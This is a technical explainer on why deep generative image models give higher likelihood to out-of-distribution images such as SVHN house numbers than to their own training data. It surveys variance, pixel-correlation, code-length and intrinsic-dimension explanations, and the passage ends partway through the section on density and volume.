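# Likelihood and local intrinsic dimension in the out-of-distribution likelihood paradox

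## What is the likelihood paradox?

The likelihood paradox is that deep generative models trained on images often assign higher likelihood to images unlike their training examples than to new images like them, yet don't generate the unlike kind. These models are neural networks that learn from a set of examples to produce new ones like them. Many can also assign any input a number, its likelihood, which one would expect to be higher for inputs that resemble the training examples. But a model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gives higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to new photographs of animals and vehicles, even though the images it generates include no house numbers.

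Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, 2018) and Choi, Jang and Alemi (*WAIC, but Why?*, 2018) independently reported the misplaced likelihoods. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, 2024) later argued that the house-number images occupy a region where the model's density is high, but that the region is so thin that the model almost never draws a sample from it.

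The practical task is out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means deciding whether an input comes from the same source as the training data (in-distribution) or from another (OOD). Classifiers handle OOD inputs badly. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a case where just rotating a handwritten digit made a network predict a different digit with high confidence. A generative model placed in front of the classifier could reject such inputs, provided its likelihoods are reliable.

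### Density and probability mass

A generative model treats an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three values per pixel, or 3,072 in total, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. This number of dimensions is called the ambient dimension, *d*. The model defines a probability density *p*(*x*) over the whole space, and the likelihood of an image *x* is the density at that point, usually given as its logarithm.

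A density is not a probability, and can be far larger than 1. To get a probability one has to integrate the density over some region Ω:

$$P(\Omega) = \int_\Omega p(x)\,dx$$

This integral is the region's probability mass, the chance that a sample from the model lands there.

A region can have high density but very low probability, even on a line. Suppose a model spreads all but one millionth of its probability evenly between 0 and 10, and puts the remaining millionth in an interval at 20 that is one ten-millionth wide. The density is about 0.1 between 0 and 10. In the narrow interval it is 10⁻⁶ divided by 10⁻⁷, which is 10, a hundred times higher. Ranking points by density therefore puts the narrow interval first, even though only about one in a million samples would fall there.

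In many dimensions, no such spike is necessary. Choi and colleagues give the example of a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions. Its density peaks at the origin, but nearly all of its mass lies in a shell about √784, or 28, from the origin. Samples therefore do not land near the origin, even though the density there is e³⁹², or roughly 10¹⁷⁰, times the density on the shell.

### Why a likelihood threshold looks sensible

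Training a likelihood-based model means adjusting its parameters until the average log-density of the training examples is as high as possible. This is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch, from the true data distribution *p*\* to the model *p*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p^*(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)]$$

The first term does not depend on the model, so training can change only the second, the average log-likelihood. Because a density must integrate to 1, raising it around the training images lowers it somewhere else. Unfamiliar images should therefore have low density.

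This suggests a simple detector. In its usual form, which Kim and Yoon (2026) describe in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, it sets a threshold using in-distribution data and classifies any input whose likelihood falls below it as OOD. The idea goes back at least to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop on novelty detection. The detector needs no labels or OOD examples, whereas a classifier trained to separate normal inputs from anomalies needs both. Choi and colleagues call this requirement a severe flaw when anomalies are rare, as medical seizures are, or when an adversary will invent them later.

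However, this argument has a gap, because requiring the density to integrate to 1 limits only the total mass. The density can still be arbitrarily high at a point, or in a region thin enough to contain almost no mass, such as the sliver at 20.

### How a model yields a likelihood

Generative adversarial networks produce images without a computable likelihood, and variational autoencoders (VAEs) typically provide only a lower bound on it. Autoregressive models such as PixelCNN compute the exact likelihood by multiplying the probabilities of each pixel value given the ones before it. Most work on the paradox concerns two other families, normalizing flows and diffusion models.

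A normalizing flow is an invertible network *f* that turns Gaussian noise *z*, with as many dimensions as the data, into an image *x* = *f*(*z*). To find the likelihood of an image one runs the network backwards to recover *z*, then applies the change-of-variables formula:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(z) - \log\left|\det J(z)\right|$$

Here *p*_Z is the Gaussian density and *J* is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of *f* at *z*. The determinant measures how much *f* stretches or squeezes volume near *z*. Density rises where *f* squeezes volume and falls where *f* stretches it. For example, if *f* doubles all lengths on a line, an interval of noise holding 1% of the probability mass becomes twice as wide in data space, so its density halves.

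Computing the determinant of a matrix with 3,072 rows is generally slow, so designers build flows from layers whose Jacobian determinants are quick to compute. A coupling layer splits its input into two halves, copies one half unchanged, and feeds that half to a neural network whose outputs scale and shift the other half. The layer's Jacobian is triangular, so its log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the scales. RealNVP and its successor Glow, the main flow in the 2018 experiments, both use coupling layers.

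Diffusion models start from the opposite end. A stochastic differential equation, which Kamkari and colleagues write as

$$dx_t = h(x_t,t)\,dt + g(t)\,dw_t,$$

adds random noise to an image, through the term *dw*, until almost nothing but noise remains; *h* and *g* are fixed functions that set the schedule. Running the equation in reverse turns noise into images, but the reverse version contains an unknown, the score. This is the gradient of the log-density with respect to the input, ∇ log *p*ₜ(*x*), and it points in the direction in which the density at noise level *t* rises fastest. The network learns the score at every noise level, and a sampler then follows the reversed equation from pure noise to a picture.

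The learned scores also define an ordinary differential equation whose solution is a deterministic path between an image and a noise vector. Along that path, the diffusion model behaves like a flow with infinitely many tiny layers. Its likelihood therefore depends on the same two quantities as a flow's likelihood, the Gaussian density at the noise vector and the total change of volume along the path. A numerical solver computes the volume change by adding up contributions from the trace of the score's Jacobian at each step.

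Researchers often report the likelihood in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood, divided by *d*. A lower score means a higher likelihood. A model that treated all 256 possible levels of a pixel value as equally probable would score 8. Dividing by *d* makes large differences in likelihood look small. For a 32 by 32 colour image, a difference of one bit per dimension is a factor of 2³⁰⁷² in density.

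### The 2018 experiments

The same few image datasets recur throughout this literature. In these experiments, the greyscale images are 28 by 28 pixels (*d* = 784) and the colour images are 32 by 32 (*d* = 3,072), with larger ones shrunk to that size.

| Dataset | Content |
|---|---|
| MNIST | Greyscale handwritten digits |
| Fashion-MNIST | Greyscale thumbnails of clothing |
| EMNIST | Greyscale handwritten letters, an extension of MNIST |
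| Omniglot | Greyscale handwritten characters from many alphabets |
| CIFAR-10 | Colour photographs of animals and vehicles, in ten classes |
| CIFAR-100 | Similar photographs in a hundred classes |
| SVHN | Colour crops of house numbers from street photographs |
| CelebA | Colour photographs of celebrities' faces |
| ImageNet, Tiny ImageNet | Colour photographs of many kinds of object, and a reduced version |

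"A vs. B" means the task of using a model trained on dataset A to tell A's test images from images in dataset B.

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow models, small enough to fit on a single GPU, on Fashion-MNIST and on CIFAR-10. They then measured bits per dimension on held-out images from the training dataset and on images from a dataset the model was not trained on. For comparison, they also trained Glow on MNIST and on SVHN.

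| Glow trained on | Own test images | OOD images | Same OOD images, under a Glow trained on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 | MNIST: 1.833 | 1.262 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | SVHN: 2.389 | 2.057 |

The house numbers score more than one bit per dimension better than the photographs, which adds up to about 3,300 bits over 3,072 dimensions. The last column is also odd, because a model trained only on animals and vehicles needs only a third of a bit more per dimension to encode house numbers than a model trained on them.

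A few outlier images could skew an average, so the team also plotted the whole distribution of likelihoods. The entire SVHN histogram sat to the right of the CIFAR-10 histogram, at higher likelihoods. They found the same thing with CelebA as the training set and SVHN as the unfamiliar one. A Glow trained on ImageNet assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN than to ImageNet by a wide margin, and to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by a modest one. RealNVP showed the same pattern as Glow, and so did a PixelCNN and a VAE, which have quite different designs.

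Stopping training early would not have helped, because SVHN had a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 throughout training. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows barely changed the gap. The team also split the likelihood into the two terms of the change-of-variables formula. SVHN scored slightly lower than CIFAR-10 on the Gaussian term, as it should, but the volume term reversed the order. However, SVHN still had the higher likelihood when they rebuilt Glow so that the volume term was the same for every input, so that term cannot fully explain the result.

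Extreme inputs give a first hint of which images the models assign high likelihood. Under the CIFAR-10 model, a uniform grey image scored 0.589 bits per dimension, a far higher likelihood than any of the real datasets, while random noise scored 15.773. A likelihood threshold would reject the noise but accept the grey image.

### Measuring the reversal with AUROC

Bits per dimension are averages, but a detector has to decide about single images. The usual measure of how well it does this is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD images the detector flags correctly against the share of in-distribution images it flags by mistake, as the detection threshold varies. The AUROC is also the probability that a randomly picked in-distribution image gets a higher likelihood than a randomly picked OOD image. Perfect separation gives 1 and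 random guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the OOD image gets the higher likelihood more often than not.

The flow that Kamkari and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 scores 0.063 on CIFAR-10 vs. SVHN, meaning that it gives a CIFAR-10 photograph a higher likelihood than an SVHN house number only about 6% of the time. This is worse than random guessing, which would score 0.5. The likelihoods separate the two datasets very well but rank them in the wrong order.

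Choi and colleagues had found almost the same value, 0.075, with their own Glow in 2018. Their VAE, trained on Fashion-MNIST, showed a milder reversal, scoring 0.423 against MNIST. But their CIFAR-10 Glow detected pure noise perfectly and scored 0.756 against CelebA. Kamkari and colleagues' flow, which has a different type of coupling layer, scores only 0.391 on that pair. The direction of the ranking for CelebA therefore depends on the model, while both flows strongly reverse the ranking for SVHN.

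As a remedy, *WAIC, but Why?* proposed training five models and scoring an image by its average log-likelihood minus the variance across the five, a quantity based on the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion. On CIFAR-10 vs. SVHN, the detection score rose from 0.075 to a perfect 1. This surprised the team, who had shown on a toy Gaussian that the criterion favours the point of highest density, just as plain likelihood does. They took the success as a sign that nobody yet understood the limits of likelihood for this task.

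Later models have the same problem. The diffusion model of Kamkari and colleagues generates much better images than their flow, but it scores 0.064 on CIFAR-10 vs. SVHN. Diffusion likelihoods are numerical estimates, so an inaccurate solver could have caused this result. The team increased the number of solver steps, and then the number of random samples used for the volume estimate, but the order of the two datasets did not change.

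Using a larger model does not seem to solve the paradox either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compared RealNVP flows of several sizes trained on CelebA, and the flows that fitted the faces better were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. A Diffusion Transformer, a more modern design, also failed, although that test used the model's training loss instead of its likelihood. The problem still counts as open in 2026. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) treats likelihood as an unreliable indicator of OOD inputs, and *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists five families of proposed fixes, all of which still base their decisions on a few numbers computed from the likelihood.

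### High likelihood, but never generated

The samples these models generate make it hard to argue that a model which rates house numbers so highly has simply learned the wrong distribution. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and the Likelihood Paradox*, a plain-language account of the 2024 work, Kamkari stresses that a model trained on Fashion-MNIST generates clothes and never anything even remotely like an MNIST digit. This claim rests on looking at samples, so "never" means that digits are too rare to turn up, not that their probability is zero. An explanation of the paradox still has to show how digits can be so rare when the model gives them a higher density than clothes.

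The contrast is sharper for images that the models generate. When Kamkari and colleagues compared samples from their CIFAR-10 flow with SVHN images under the same flow, the AUROC was 0.014, lower than the 0.063 for real photographs. For the diffusion model it was 0.000 to three decimal places, so practically every house number had a higher likelihood than practically every generated image. The effect appears even when likelihood separates the real datasets correctly. Their MNIST flow distinguishes real digits from clothing perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but its generated digits almost always have lower likelihoods than clothing, with an AUROC of 0.007. A model's samples can thus come mostly from regions where its density is comparatively low.

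The reversal also occurs in only one direction. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on SVHN instead, it gave CIFAR-10 photographs lower likelihood than house numbers, as the threshold rule requires. A Glow trained on MNIST likewise gave Fashion-MNIST images lower likelihood than digits. In the 2024 experiments, the flow trained on SVHN scores 0.987 against CIFAR-10, and the diffusion model scores 0.996. Reversing the rule to reject images whose likelihood is too high therefore would not fix the problem. It would raise the flow's score on CIFAR-10 vs. SVHN from 0.063 to 0.937, but lower its score on SVHN vs. CIFAR-10 from 0.987 to 0.013.

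The simpler of the two datasets apparently gets the higher likelihood, whichever one the model was trained on. House numbers are simpler than photographs of animals, and digits are simpler than clothes. The pattern does not always hold. Kamkari and colleagues found that their Fashion-MNIST flow assigns higher likelihoods to Omniglot characters than to clothing (0.085), while their diffusion model, trained on the same clothing, assigns higher likelihoods to the clothing (0.952).

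### Manifolds and local intrinsic dimension

"Simpler" is so far only an impression. One way to measure it uses geometry and relies on the manifold hypothesis, which holds that natural data lie on or near manifolds of much lower dimension than the *d*-dimensional space that contains them. Manifolds are smooth curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional relatives.

Data on a circle in the plane has an ambient dimension of 2, because each point has two coordinates. But at any point the data extends in only one independent direction, forwards or backwards along the circle, so the point's local intrinsic dimension (LID) is 1. The same idea applies to images. A blank greyscale picture has 784 pixel values, but they are all equal, so the set of blank pictures forms a line from black to white and has an LID of 1. A handwritten digit has a higher LID because it can vary in slant, thickness and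 curl, and a photograph of a dog can presumably vary in many more ways.

LID is called "local" because it can vary between points in the same dataset. Image datasets often concentrate on several separate manifolds of different dimensions, known as a union of manifolds. Kamkari and colleagues illustrate this with a toy dataset shaped like a lollipop. Points in the round candy have LID 2, points on the stick have LID 1, and an isolated point off to the side has LID 0.

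A trained model also has a LID, in a looser sense. The density of a flow or diffusion model covers all *d* dimensions, so it is never exactly confined to a curve or a surface. A model fitted to the circle concentrates its density in a thin ring. For practical purposes, the density at a point on the ring extends only along the circle, so the model's LID there is 1. LID can be counted the same way at a point far from any training data, wherever the model has put some density. It depends on the model as well as the image, so a picture of a house number may have one LID under a model trained on house numbers and another under a model trained on animals and vehicles.

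## Why do models give high likelihood to simple images?

Several explanations of the paradox cover why models assign high density to simple images but not why the models don't generate such images. The earliest explanation uses little more than the mean and variance of the pixel values.

### Smaller variance around the same mean

Suppose a model is a one-dimensional Gaussian with variance *s*², and we evaluate it on data with the same mean but variance *v*. The average log-density of these data is a constant minus *v*/(2*s*²). Data that cluster more tightly around the mean than the training data therefore get a higher average log-density, even though the model wasn't trained on them.

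Nalisnick and colleagues extended this reasoning to deep models. Near any point *x*₀ one can approximate the log-density by a quadratic. They averaged the quadratic over the unfamiliar data *q* and over the training data *p*\*, then subtracted. If both datasets have mean *x*₀, the linear terms cancel, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(H\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\big)$$

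Here *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the log-density at *x*₀, and the Σs are the covariance matrices of the two datasets. If the log-density curves downwards around *x*₀, as it does around the peak of a Gaussian, the dataset with the smaller variance gets the higher likelihood on average.

For the version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every input, the expression becomes simple enough to fill in. With SVHN as *q* and CIFAR-10 as *p*\*, it is

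$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left[12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right]$$

where σ² is the variance of the flow's Gaussian noise and the αs, one for each colour channel, depend on the network's weights. The three numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's pixel variance exceeds SVHN's in each channel, added up over all pixel positions (in the first channel, 61.9 against 49.6). Squares are never negative, so the house numbers win whatever weights training arrives at. This would explain why neither stopping early nor averaging five Glows made a difference.

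The argument also predicts the right direction, since swapping the two datasets flips the sign. It fits the ImageNet results too, because ImageNet has a larger variance than CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN. Nalisnick and colleagues could also raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images by "greying" them, which means moving every pixel value towards the middle of the range.

But the assumptions are strong. The mean values of the two datasets differ by up to 38 levels out of 256 in some dimensions. The quadratic is fitted at the average image, a blur that resembles no photograph, but it has to hold for real photographs too. The calculation also covers only constant-volume flows, not the standard Glow.

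Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, tested the variance argument directly. They added faint random noise to the SVHN images and scored them with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The noise raised SVHN's pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still far below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, so the variance argument predicts that SVHN should still get higher likelihoods. Instead, its likelihoods fell below those of CIFAR-10. The paper gives 0.0064 as the variance of the noise, but the reported change fits a standard deviation of 0.0064, which is less than two pixel levels. SVHN has the smaller variance either way, so variance cannot be what decides the ranking, at least for a standard Glow.

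### Local pixel correlations

Noise that weak hardly changes a picture's content, overall brightness or contrast. But it makes the picture less smooth from one pixel to the next, and according to another line of work, flows mostly learn this kind of smoothness.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, argue that flows learn correlations between nearby pixels and ways of turning images into noise that aren't specific to the training images. Coupling layers make this easy. Each layer copies some pixels and scales and shifts the others. When a copied pixel is next to one being changed, the layer's network can predict the changed pixel closely just because adjacent pixels tend to look alike. *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (2022), which builds on this work, adds that coupling layers also co-adapt, so that earlier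 layers pass on information about the pixels a later layer has to predict.

This knowledge is general enough to apply to house numbers as well as to animals and vehicles. It works better on smooth images, because the flow can predict a pixel in a smooth patch almost exactly from its neighbours. The remaining error is small, so the flow can map a wide range of noise values to a narrow range of pixel values, which raises the density. This fits the 2018 finding that the volume term is higher for SVHN than for CIFAR-10. Lu and colleagues found that the likelihood also follows the volume term closely within CIFAR-10. They ranked the test images by their likelihood under Glow and compared this ranking with the ranking by each of the likelihood's two parts. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.9975 for the volume term and only 0.588 for the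 Gaussian term.

In a constant-volume flow, the volume term is the same for every image, so it cannot explain why simple images get higher likelihood. Presumably the small prediction errors of smooth images instead produce noise vectors closer to the origin, where the Gaussian density is higher.

If local correlations cause the problem, making them harder to use should help. Kirichenko and colleagues changed the coupling layers to push the flow towards the content of the images, and detection improved. *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* describes one such change, a bottleneck, which is a layer in the network that computes shifts and scales, made too narrow to pass on pixel-level detail. Another remedy is to train the flow on embeddings instead of pixels. Embeddings are the summary vectors that a separately trained network produces for each image. Schirrmeister and colleagues also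 studied architecture, in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions* (2020). According to Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, that work found that flows can detect OOD images better, in some settings, when fully connected networks replace the convolutional ones inside them. Unlike fully connected networks, convolutional networks have a built-in preference for relations between nearby pixels.

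Kirichenko and colleagues report that the properties that let a flow generate sharp, faithful images can make it worse at detecting out-of-distribution ones. Fine detail is a large part of what makes a sample look real, so a flow that didn't model it would generate less realistic images.

Kirichenko and colleagues studied flows, and the other models that show the paradox have no coupling layers, but something similar seems to happen in diffusion models. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) breaks a bound on the likelihood into contributions from each noise level, and finds that an image's complexity strongly affects the contributions from low noise levels. At those levels only the finest detail is missing, so the network again has to fill in pixels from their surroundings.

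### Likelihood as code length

An ideal code for a source gives an outcome of probability *P* a length of −log₂ *P* bits, so probable outcomes get short codes. Digital images take a finite set of values, and on the scale used for bits per dimension, a model's density at an image is roughly the probability of that exact image. The negative log-likelihood is therefore roughly the length of the file that a compressor built from the model would produce, whatever the model's architecture.

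This works in practice. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-Preserving Maps* (Li, Basri and Kluger, 2025) describes such a compressor, built from a diffusion model that scores 2.35 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10. The compressed images took 2.37 bits per dimension.

Encoding a CIFAR-10 photograph with the 2018 Glow takes about 10,600 bits, while an SVHN house number takes about 7,300. The reversal is much less surprising when likelihood is expressed as code length. Fur and foliage contain a lot of unpredictable detail, and a compressor needs bits to encode all of it, even if it was designed for photographs of animals. A blurry digit on a plain wall contains less of this detail, so it can take fewer bits even when the compressor is badly suited to house numbers.

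The random noise in the noise test has a standard deviation of 0.0064, or about 1.6 pixel levels. Its entropy is around 2.8 bits per pixel value, and no code can describe the noisy images in fewer bits than that on average. Without the noise, the 2018 Glow needed only 2.4 bits per value to encode an entire SVHN image. Noise too faint to affect the variance is therefore large enough to remove much of SVHN's likelihood advantage.

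In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019), Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues argue that the paradox arises mainly because the likelihood of an input depends too much on its complexity. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), in one experiment they start with random noise, average neighbouring pixels in blocks, scale the result back up to the original size and repeat. The image becomes simpler at every step but never resembles the training data. The experiment supports the claim that simplicity alone can raise the likelihood.

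They then subtracted the effect. An ordinary image compressor such as PNG, which knows nothing about the training set, gives an estimate of complexity. Let *L*(*x*) be the size of the compressed image in bits per dimension, and ℓ(*x*) the model's log-likelihood in the same unit. The corrected score is

$$\ell(x) + L(x)$$

and a low value marks an input as OOD. Suppose the model needs 3.5 bits per dimension for a photograph that the general compressor stores in 5. The score is −3.5 + 5, or 1.5. If a house number takes 2.4 bits under the model and 3.4 under the compressor, it scores 1.0. The house number has the higher likelihood, but the photograph has the higher corrected score, because the model's training saved more bits on it.

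A compressor is a kind of probability model, since shorter files correspond to more probable images. If *p*₀ is the distribution it implies, then *L*(*x*) is −log₂ *p*₀(*x*) per dimension, and the sum becomes the logarithm of the ratio *p*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*). The sum therefore measures how much more probable the image is under the trained model than under a generic one. Serrà and colleagues compare this to Bayesian model comparison, and report that the score does about as well as existing detectors or better.

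Ren and colleagues also use a ratio, but derive it differently, in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019). They treat an input as having a background part, made of statistics that many inputs share, and a semantic part that is particular to the training data. They train a second model of the same kind on randomly perturbed inputs. The perturbations destroy much of the semantic content, so the second model learns mainly background. Subtracting its log-likelihood from that of the first should cancel the background and leave the semantic part. The method is not limited to images, and they also tested it on short bacterial DNA sequences, using classes discovered up to a certain date as the training data and those discovered later as the OOD data.

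Both corrections assume that simplicity, or background, is a nuisance that one can measure separately and remove. They do little to explain why a trained network is so sensitive to it.

### The same ranking across very different networks

Lu and colleagues study how general this sensitivity is. They separate a trained network from the density estimator built on top of it, which lets them include networks not designed to have a likelihood.

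The team used two kinds of estimator. Autoregressive estimators work as in PixelCNN, and the team applied them to PixelCNN's successor, PixelCNN++, and to iGPT, a transformer that predicts images pixel by pixel. Jacobian-based estimators extend the change-of-variables formula, which already covers Glow and diffusion models, to other networks. Two of these, I-JEPA and DINOv2, turn images into feature vectors and don't generate anything. Their Jacobian isn't square and has no determinant, so the team multiplied its nonzero singular values, the factors by which it stretches different directions. The result doesn't necessarily integrate to 1, so it's a density only in a loose sense.

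In the main experiment, which used no OOD data, the team ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by estimated density. They compared each ranking with two outside measures of simplicity, a small JPEG file and small differences between neighbouring pixels. Positive correlations mean that simpler images get higher density.

| Network | Correlation with JPEG simplicity | Correlation with pixel smoothness |
|---|---|---|
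| I-JEPA | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Diffusion model | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| iGPT | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The networks also rank the images similarly. The diffusion model's ranking correlates at 0.89 with that of PixelCNN++, even though it was trained on 64 by 64 pixel ImageNet images and the CIFAR-10 images had to be enlarged for it. The paradox between CIFAR-10 and SVHN thus looks like one instance of an ordering that already exists within CIFAR-10.

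DINOv2 is the exception. Its ranking of CIFAR-10 images is almost uncorrelated with those of the diffusion model (−0.05), PixelCNN++ (−0.07) and iGPT (−0.02). Lu and colleagues attribute this to the enlargement of small images combined with some bias specific to DINOv2. Enlargement can't be the whole reason, because I-JEPA and the diffusion model also received enlarged images. DINOv2 did fit the pattern on a set of higher-resolution ImageNet photographs of eagles, where the three networks correlated with each other at 0.54 to 0.57 and with JPEG simplicity at 0.51 to 0.66. This result is reassuring, but it covers only one kind of picture.

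To test whether the networks give high likelihood to simple images only because they saw many of them in training, the team retrained them on just the tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images with the lowest density, which are the most complex. They then trained on only the single lowest-density image, which was the same for all three networks. The table shows how well the resulting rankings of the test images match the ranking after normal training. Where there are two values, they come from two points during the retraining.

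| Network | Most complex tenth | Single image | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGPT | 0.80, 0.94 | 0.96, 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Glow | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.89, 0.84 | 0.48 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.91, 0.98 | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.02 |

Training iGPT on a single cluttered photograph is enough to produce nearly all of its usual bias toward simple images. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's density mainly reflects how common such images were in training. It fits the local-correlation account quite well, because even one photograph contains about a thousand pixels from which a network can learn that neighbouring pixels are usually similar. The result does not hold for PixelCNN++. Lu and colleagues suspect that it overfits the colours and textures of its one training image, and its ranking does seem to follow resemblance to that image. The last column shows that Glow has a moderate bias toward simple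 images before any training, so part of its bias comes from the architecture, whereas iGPT and PixelCNN++ acquire theirs entirely through training.

Lu and colleagues also claim that complexity corrections leave the bias in place, because a Glow score with a JPEG correction still correlates at 0.96 with JPEG simplicity. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because their correction may have the wrong sign. They define their JPEG measure as the *negative* of the file size, and the name of their score ("Glow+JPEG complexity") suggests that they add this measure to the log-likelihood. That would reinforce the preference for simple images, whereas Serrà's correction adds the file size itself.

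### Data without neighbouring pixels

If correlations between neighbouring values cause the effect, it should be weaker in data whose values have no neighbours. Ordinary tables, with columns such as age, blood pressure and income, are a natural test case.

Kim, Phee and Yoon trained flows on all 47 tabular datasets in the anomaly-detection benchmark ADBench and used plain likelihood as the score. The average AUROC was 0.858, higher than for any of the 13 other detectors they tried. The AUROC was below 0.5 on only one dataset, *yeast* (0.465), where eight of the 13 other detectors also scored below 0.5.

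The team calls a flow's failure "counterintuitive" only if most of the other detectors beat the flow, and all of those that do beat it by more than a set margin. No dataset met this criterion. The criterion is lenient, since a single detector that is only slightly better than the flow is enough to rule out a counterintuitive failure. But the count of one reversal in 47 doesn't depend on it.

Kim and colleagues give two reasons. Tables mostly have fewer than 100 columns, compared with CIFAR-10's 3,072 values per image, and their columns are only weakly related. To measure the second property, they estimated the intrinsic dimension of each dataset as a whole and divided it by the ambient dimension, reasoning that strongly correlated values leave the data fewer directions to vary in. The ratio was 2% or less for all four image datasets they examined, and 40% to 80% for some of the tables.

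They also tested the effect of dimension on images by reducing CIFAR-100 and SVHN to a limited number of roughly independent components and training a RealNVP flow on these. The AUROC for CIFAR-100 vs. SVHN was 0.084 with 1,024 components and 0.349 with 30, so lowering the dimension weakened the reversal but left the AUROC below chance. Likelihood seems to work better on embeddings. It beat all six deep detectors in the comparison on nine of ten sets of image and text embeddings, which is consistent with the advice to avoid applying flows to raw pixels.

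The study leaves some doubt about the cause. It excludes raw genomic tables, which have tens of thousands of strongly correlated columns and would be the best test of the explanation. Nobody knows whether the anomalies in these tables are simpler than the normal rows. If they aren't, likelihood might work well there for the same reason it works on SVHN vs. CIFAR-10.

### Modelling the coarse picture first

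Another way to test the local-correlation account would be to change how a model handles detail. The diffusion model of Li, Basri and Kluger is a cascade in which one part models a small, coarse version of the image and another adds the fine detail given the coarse version. They chose a split that preserves volume, so the likelihoods of the parts combine into a proper likelihood for the whole image. On CIFAR-10 vs. SVHN, the best version has an AUROC of 0.74, against 0.24 for Glow in the same comparison.

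Li and colleagues computed the 0.74 with a typicality test rather than the likelihood itself. The test, from Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, measures how far an input's log-likelihood lies from the usual value in either direction. It flags house numbers whether their likelihood is unusually low or unusually high, so the cascade might still show the reversal and give them higher likelihoods than the photographs.

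### High density without samples

The local-correlation and code-length accounts are best combined into one explanation of the high density. Training on almost any natural image teaches a network that nearby pixels are similar. An image that follows this rule everywhere takes few bits to describe, which means it has high density. This explains the result for the uniform grey image, why the reversal happens in only one direction, and why the effect persists after retraining on complex images. The variance argument describes a real tendency, as greying shows, but the noise test rules it out as the general cause. It is less clear why so many different networks rank images in nearly the same order, and Lu and colleagues call this an open problem.

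None of this explains why SVHN house numbers never appear among the samples. If anything, the code-length account makes their absence more puzzling. A gap of 3,300 bits means that the Glow trained on CIFAR-10 should generate one specific, typical SVHN image 2³³⁰⁰ times as often as one specific, typical CIFAR-10 photograph. The two corrections don't explain the absence either, because dividing by a background model changes an image's score but not what the model generates.

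The variance argument comes closest to an answer. Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. A Gaussian in many dimensions almost never produces samples near its centre, because there is so little volume there compared with further out. But the variance argument only compares average log-densities and doesn't account for volume. The chance of sampling a simple image depends on probability mass, and therefore on both the density and the volume of the region that simple images occupy.

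## How can images with high likelihood never be generated?

A model can give simple images high likelihood and still never generate them, because there are so few of them. For example, the Glow trained on CIFAR-10 assigns the uniform grey image from the 2018 experiments 0.589 bits per dimension, so its chance of generating exactly that image is roughly 2⁻¹⁸⁰⁰. This is about 2⁸⁸⁰⁰ times its chance of generating one particular, typical photograph. But there are only 256³, or 2²⁴, images of a single flat colour. Even if all of them were as probable as the grey one, the chance of generating any of them would be about 2⁻¹⁷⁸⁰. There are vastly more photographs, although each is far less probable.

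The 2018 results allow a rough estimate of the total probability that the CIFAR-10 Glow gives to house numbers, even though nobody knows how many 32 by 32 images count as house numbers. The Glow trained on SVHN needed a third of a bit less per dimension for house numbers than the CIFAR-10 Glow did, so it gave a typical one about 2¹⁰²⁰ times the probability. The SVHN model's probabilities for all house numbers add up to at most 1. If the ratio is similar from one house number to the next, the CIFAR-10 model's probabilities for them add up to at most about 2⁻¹⁰²⁰, which is low enough for the model never to generate one.

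Kamkari and colleagues make this argument in geometric terms. They credit the basic idea, that OOD images can have high density and little mass, to Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, 2021). They add local intrinsic dimension as a way to tell which high-density regions have little mass.

### Density times volume

The mass of a region is its average density multiplied by its volume. Kamkari and colleagues rearrange this to define the volume that a model assigns around a point as mass divided by density. This volume measures how much space the model's density takes up around that point, rather than the size of a region chosen in advance. It ignores directions in which the density drops almost immediately.

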